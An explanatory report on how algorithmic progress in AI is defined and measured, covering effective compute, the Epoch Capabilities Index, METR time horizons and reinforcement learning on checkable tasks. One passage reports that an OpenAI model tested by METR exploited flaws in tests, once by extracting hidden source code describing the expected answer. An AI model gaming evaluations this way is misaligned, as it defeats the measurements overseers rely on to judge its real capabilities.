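# The algorithmic changes behind faster AI progress since 2025, and how their size is measured

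## How do better algorithms differ from more compute?

Developers improve the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad ways. They train the models with more computing power, and they learn to get more out of the computing power they have. Both have gone on for well over a decade, but models began improving faster in 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Many researchers credit much of this speedup to new methods, above all the training behind "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

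Judging that claim requires separating the effects of better algorithms and more compute, which is hard because almost every new model changes both at once.

### How developers make a model and measure it

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that this simple process produces. Post-training is everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training pushes it towards whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities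 for pacing the frontier* that models at Anthropic, which makes Claude, learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to company statements that the forum user backslashN (2026) collected in *backslashN's Shortform*. A cheaper chip lets a developer afford more operations, but it doesn't change how many a given training run needs. The newest model doesn't always use the most compute. Edelman, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because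 it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Researchers judge a pretrained model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large held-out sample. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as *e* raised to the loss, which gives 2 and 4 in these two cases. Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same sample. OpenAI, for instance, uses a sample from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

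Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and a formula fitted to that regularity is a scaling law. A simple version is

loss = E + A / C^b

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of small training runs. Because C sits under an exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same *fraction* of the loss above the floor. This is why the field talks about compute in multiples and draws its graphs on logarithmic axes.

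As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a model can become far more useful in post-training while its pretraining loss stays the same. Researchers measure those gains with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way to grade the answers. But models reach the top of the scale within a few years, and developers can tune a model to do well on the test without making it much better at real work.

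### What the word "algorithm" covers

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods, architecture or data that gives the same capability for less training compute, or more capability for the same compute. This is much broader than the everyday sense of "algorithm". It includes changes to the architecture, meaning how the parts of the network connect. The best-known example is the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer in 2017–2018. It also includes changes to the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's weights after each batch of examples), the training method, the choice and cleaning of data, and how people use the finished model at inference, when it answers a question or carries out a task.

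Algorithmic progress here includes better data, which is why Anson Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, prefers the name "software progress". Leaving data out would miss much of the effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired each year's published training recipe with each year's public text collection in small training runs. They attributed a 12.0× efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025 to data, compared with 3.7× for changes to the model.

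A model that uses more compute at inference often scores better with no increase in training compute. An estimate based only on training compute therefore treats the whole improvement as a gain in efficiency, even though the model uses more compute every time it answers. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, counts reasoning training as algorithmic progress, but accepts in the discussion below the post that using more inference compute to get better scores can make comparisons between models improper.

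The line between algorithms and hardware is also blurry. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more and sees utilization drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers do clever work to get back to 60%, and may well feel they have found a 1.5× improvement. But compared with before the purchase, the company is running more chips at the same utilization, so counting both the new chips and the 1.5× counts part of the growth twice. Because training compute is defined above as operations actually performed, all of the growth in this example counts as compute.

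### From a better method to a number

Researchers usually measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in compute that would have produced the same improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes estimating this by training a small model with the innovation, then working out how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it. If it would need twice as much, the gain is 2×. Some laboratories call this a "compute multiplier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in dollars, quoted by Byrnes: with a 2× multiplier, a developer can score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

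Multiplying up all the gains since some reference date gives a model's efficiency relative to that date, and from there it is a short step to the central formula:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

In the scaling law, a better method replaces C with kC, where k is the efficiency. The model performs as if its developer had used k times as much compute with the old methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the simplest case in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025): doubling the compute and halving the amount the algorithms need increases effective compute fourfold.

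The formula assumes that k is one number, but often it isn't. If a new method changes the exponent in the scaling law as well as the constant, so that loss falls faster with each added FLOP, then k grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho reads the Transformer's advantage off their curves as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the advantage has to be stated for a particular amount of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes innovations that help at every size from those that help only in large models; in its experiments, the second kind made the smallest models worse.

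The direction of the comparison is also ambiguous, as Ho noted earlier in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). One can ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a model of 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match a model of 2020. The two numbers need not be equal, though people often treat them as the same. The result also depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. In one analysis of image recognition that Ho cites, the estimated time for the required compute to halve varied by up to a factor of ten depending on the target score. METR's definition uses the first direction and gives the team with the old methods about three months to adapt them to the extra compute.

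### A worked example

Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year. A developer who trained with 10²⁵ FLOP last year trains with 4 × 10²⁵ this year, and gets a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ with last year's methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pretraining efficiency has historically grown slightly less than 3× a year.

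If efficiency improves at double the pace, two years of gains arrive in one. Because gains compound, efficiency then grows 3 × 3 = 9× a year, not 6×, and effective compute grows 4 × 9 = 36× a year.

Overall progress has sped up by about 44%. Speed here depends on how long a given multiplication takes, so the growth factors of 12 and 36 are compared by their logarithms (log 36 / log 12 ≈ 1.44) rather than by their ratio. The speed of algorithmic progress has doubled, but overall progress has sped up less because compute, which supplied about 56% of the original growth (log 4 / log 12), is still growing at the same rate.

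| | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4× | 3× | 12× | 1 |
| Efficiency at double pace | 4× | 9× | 36× | 1.44 |
| The same, with compute at half its old pace | 2× | 9× | 18× | 1.16 |
| Efficiency fast enough to double the overall pace | 4× | 36× | 144× | 2 |

On these numbers, better algorithms alone could double the speed of AI progress only if efficiency gains rose from 3× to 36× a year, about 3.3 times their old pace on a log scale (last row).

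The same arithmetic applies to any quantity that grows by multiplication. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task AI models can complete went from growing about 3.3× a year to about 10× a year, and correctly describes this as twice as fast. METR's forecasting survey asked about a threefold acceleration, meaning that six years of past growth in effective compute would fit into two. If effective compute had been growing 12× a year, it would then grow 12³, or 1,728×, a year.

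### Steps and slopes

On a graph of the logarithm of effective compute over time, steady progress is a straight line. A new method can raise the line once without changing its slope (a step), or make the line steeper, so that each later year brings more progress than it would have before (a change of slope).

A one-off gain and a lasting increase in the rate of progress can be nearly indistinguishable in the short run, but the difference becomes enormous in the long run. If progress starts at 12× a year, a one-off gain of 10× is worth about eleven months of progress at that rate. After two years, that gain leaves models 10× ahead of the old trend, while a lasting rise to 36× a year leaves them 9× ahead, a difference too small for any existing measurement to detect. After four years, models are still 10× ahead with the one-off gain, but 81× ahead with the faster rate.

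There is now a similar dispute about Anthropic's models. METR published a graph of their scores on Anthropic's own capability index, which also covers models the company has not released. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with several trend lines. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the points quite well. With so few points, more than one combination of jump and slope will fit.

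A one-time algorithmic change can also look like steady progress if its benefit grows with scale. Byrnes gives a hypothetical in which the field switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing until 2025 except to train ever larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 sizes than at 2018 sizes, a standard analysis would show seven years of steady algorithmic improvement, even though the only algorithmic change was the switch in 2018.

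### Leading and catching up

Efficiency gains produce two kinds of progress, a distinction Scher sets out most fully. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match what a model has already done. Frontier progress is what better methods add to the most capable models, at the largest scale of compute in use. Catch-up progress is easy to measure, but people are often asking about frontier progress.

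To measure catch-up, researchers need only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI (2020) tracked how much compute it took each year to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012. To measure frontier progress, researchers need to know how well a model would have done if its developer had used today's budget with older methods. Developers don't spend such budgets on outdated methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

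The two rates can differ for several reasons. Followers know that a capability is achievable, and they sometimes know how to achieve it. They can also train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho mentions, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, roughly a thirtyfold gain if one ignores the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but it does not by itself improve the largest models, because they have no stronger model to learn from. Better methods could instead matter most at the frontier if extra compute yields diminishing returns there. Scher doubts that returns fall as steeply on practical tasks as they do on loss.

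Catch-up progress determines how soon a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets. Frontier progress is harder to measure, but it is more relevant to the acceleration since 2024, which shows up in the best models available at each date.

### Three separate questions

The claim that new algorithms sped up AI raises three questions: whether progress sped up at all, what caused the speedup, and how large each cause was. Dates and scores can answer the first, provided the measurement scale is fair and the change is more than a single step. They can't answer the second, because different causes can produce the same speedup. In the worked example, the overall pace would double whether efficiency growth rose from 3× to 36× a year or compute growth rose from 4× to 48×. Answering the third requires an estimate of how good the models would have been without the method in question, at a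 training scale where almost nobody outside a few companies can run the experiment.

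## Did AI progress speed up, and when?

Measuring whether progress sped up requires comparing models released years apart, and no single benchmark covers that range. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. Two scales cover a wide enough range of models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that a model can complete. Scores on both started rising faster in 2024, but people disagree about how much of that change comes from the models and how much from the way the scales measure them.

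### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They give each model *m* a single ability, C, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A steeper slope means that the same difference in ability produces a bigger difference in score.

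A computer estimates ability, difficulty and slope together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Researchers can therefore compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models were tested on both. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with three scores or fewer. The fitting method doesn't use release dates or training compute, but Ho and colleagues add them afterwards to estimate algorithmic efficiency.

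The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the zero and unit by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the distance between those two models. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but this doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable.

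A single number also hides how a model's ability varies between kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

### The bend in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the ECI. It fitted two straight lines that meet at one date, tried 5,000 possible dates, and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

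Seventeen data points leave the size and date of the speedup uncertain. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The bent line beat a single straight line in 90% of the resamples on one standard criterion, and in about 80% on another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Epoch did not compare it with a curve that steepens gradually. The whole date interval falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which is evidence against crediting those models with the whole speedup.

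Fits of this kind also produce false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested a similar detector on synthetic data with no acceleration, and it detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data it found a break in April 2024 too, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold change they had required to count an acceleration as detected.

Epoch AI later divided the models by type instead of by date. In its data from 1 September 2026, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. That gap of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

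This division is rough, because Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Progress among the non-reasoning models was also uneven. Their record score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the eleven months after GPT-4, then climbed 11 points in the following year.

### METR's time horizon

METR's scale starts from people. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on a collection of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs:

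P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon of o3, released in April 2025, was about 110 minutes.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour horizon can have much more or less than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the task, so someone who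 already knew the code would often need much less time.

In the original study, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019, with signs of a faster pace in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He thought progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, a smaller speedup than some had expected from the large increase in reinforcement learning.

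The estimate changed again when METR revised its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-tested 14 models and reused the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Period covered by the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
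|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both METR's original and revised tasks, but the size of the speedup depends on which set is used. When METR revised the tasks, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Epoch AI applied its two-line method to METR's data and estimated that growth sped up in October 2024, by only 40%.

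Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's original estimates put Claude 3 Opus at 6 minutes in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 minutes that October. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore reflect how little difficulty rises in this range. This does not explain the growth since then, from half an hour to several hours.

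Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although some of these times rest on a few attempts and others are guesses. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

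### Eight curves, four measures

An acceleration can take shapes other than a straight line with one bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

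The simplest candidate was a single straight line, meaning no acceleration. The second used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the third allowed a bend at any date if the data justified one. The other five steepen continuously, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

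A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a stiff one, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, checked it against the models that came later, added one more observation, and repeated. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because companies now release models more often, and a run of small releases can look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

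On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line did poorly, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact rate. The result also involves some hindsight, because Epoch chose its candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had pulled ahead. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

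WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch offers two explanations. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the test's conditions, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

### Readings from 2026

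The faster pace on the ECI continued into the middle of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, close to the reasoning trend's 162.0 for that date. By mid-August the trend had reached 164.5, but none of the models Epoch AI had scored had beaten the record. The record was still inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval, so the gap is not evidence of a slowdown. The public scores don't show a second acceleration either, though METR has reported that AI may be doubling the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

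The time horizon has become much harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecasts for software were far too conservative. But she didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the best models now solve nearly all of METR's tasks. Few of the remaining tasks are very long, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

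Recent progress looks steadier when measured by the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw this horizon grow rapidly up to o3 and then return to roughly its earlier rate of growth, with Opus 4.6 on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. If they are right, part of the recent surge in the 50% horizon could be noise at the top of the scale.

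Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR considers none of these estimates robust, and one could fit almost any recent trend by choosing among them.

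### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

Anyone who says that AI progress sped up is assuming that a point near the top of a capability scale represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability satisfies this assumption.

The size of each step on the ECI depends on its S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves would give different sizes and fit about as well. Lewis points to a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which a clipped straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the S-curve. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, and one could always stretch or squeeze the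 scale until a bend disappears.

The time horizon has a natural unit, the minute, but minutes may not be a good unit of capability. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady improvement in a model would look exponential in minutes. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6% more of the tasks.

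Few specialists seem to dispute the basic point, and one commenter on the post wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Lewis accepts in turn that another reasonable curve would leave the overall shape of the ECI chart much the same. Only a fairly odd scale would remove the bend altogether, but the exact ratio of the slopes is not very reliable.

The jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models is better supported, because it doesn't require ECI points to be equal in size across the scale. In December 2024, the reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model released that month, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Stretching the scale would change the size of that gap but not which model scored higher.

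### Could both scales share the same flaw?

The ECI and the time horizon both bend in 2024. Lewis thinks the tests themselves may have caused both bends, in which case their agreement wouldn't confirm a speedup. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. In the ECI fit, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, which means they separate strong models more sharply. If the fit doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will appear to speed up once models are scored mainly on the newer tests.

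METR's tasks are similarly divided into two groups. The easiest quarter or so are mostly very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a different collection. Raw scores start rising faster at about the point where models finish the first group and move into the second. A longer task requires many steps to go right in succession, so a slight improvement on each step greatly increases the chance of completing the whole task.

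WeirdML, a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and no acceleration, also fits this explanation. But it fits Epoch's explanation equally well, and Lewis calls the case for an artefact far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may simply have steeper slopes, which the ECI formula is designed to handle. Refitting the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks might help to decide between the two explanations. Lewis didn't try it, expecting that too little data would remain to distinguish any bend from noise. Until someone solves this problem, agreement between the ECI and the time horizon should count as weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

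### Programming, mathematics and everything else

The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard to improve their models in both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the length of task that models can handle varies widely between fields. These trends show that models are improving outside software, but not that progress there also sped up in 2024. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

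METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, include much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results describe models in late 2026 and don't show whether they have been improving faster at work that calls for judgement since 2024.

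## How does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks work?

Training reasoning models depends on automatic grading, which is why it started with programming and mathematics. A program grades the model's many attempts at each problem, and nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from the probabilities it has just computed, so the attempts differ. A grading program gives each attempt a reward *r*, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then compares each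 attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The software then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens in the correct attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

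| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard problem is reinforced much more strongly than one of many successes on an easy problem. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This limits which problems are useful for training and is central to the dispute over whether the method can teach a model anything new.

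Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well the model should do. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem. This saves memory but requires many attempts at each problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek's version also limits how much the model gains from changing a token's probability in a single update, and adds a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Several later large training runs dropped this penalty.

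In this basic form, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour if the final answer is right, and it discourages nine good steps if a mistake in the tenth makes the answer wrong. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out only over a great many attempts.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Developers had been using reinforcement learning on language models for years, mainly to make their answers closer to what people prefer. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, date the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed description of its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1*.

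The simplest model in that report is R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, because it thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. A rule-based program rewarded correct answers and use of the markers, with equal weight. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

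On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so. Part of the gain therefore came with more computation per answer. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at training step 8,200, accuracy and solution length both jumped.

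R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the version it offered to users, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples. It then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, and afterward did more training on examples and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's outputs.

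This training used little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That left labs a lot of room to use more. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

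### From single answers to long tasks

Training a model on a mathematics problem requires only a question and an answer key. To learn to fix software or fill in an expense report, a model also needs a training environment, which defines the actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and what happens when it takes them. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In a coding environment, the model might get a copy of a project with a bug in it, and the grader would run the project's tests. In an imitation of Excel, the model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference solution.

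Long tasks make each training step much bigger. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a recent example from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, each step uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, about 49 times as many attempts as a step of R1-Zero's training. An attempt averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Some attempts take far longer than others, so Xiaomi's software pauses the unfinished ones when it has enough finished ones for a batch, then resumes them after the update. It also discards groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

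A pass or fail gives little information about an attempt of that length. Xiaomi therefore uses AI agents to compare the attempts within a group, so that an efficient solution gets a higher reward than a clumsy one that also passes the tests. For the larger of its two models, this grading took 12.7% of the reinforcement-learning budget, generating the attempts took 43.8%, and updating the model took 43.5%. The whole stage cost $2.6 million, and the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during it. For the smaller model, the stage cost $0.9 million and the score rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

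### Who builds the environments, and what they cost

Specialised startups build many of the environments. The research firm SemiAnalysis found more than 35 such startups when it surveyed the market. Firms that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Surge and Mercor, now sell environments as well. AI laboratories also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people in the business through interviews and written answers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, though an especially complex software task can occasionally reach $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee gave a price of about $300,000 for a good imitation of a complex product like Slack. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments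 in a year. That is small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI is forecast to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

Software can generate tasks for far less. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a machine-made environment cost $4.10 and a task $0.18, less than a thousandth of the usual price of a commissioned task. Generated tasks can still be difficult. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that one of its own models solved only 12% of a sample of its synthetic tasks, and the best closed models it tried solved at most 62%. Training on synthetic tasks alone also improved scores on three outside benchmarks of tool use, so the model had learned skills that carried over beyond DeepSeek's generated tasks.

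Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues against buying cheap tasks in bulk. The company estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 of compute on each task during training, more than most tasks cost to build. If the model learns little from a poor task, most of that money is wasted. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is reasonable if its compute estimate is right.

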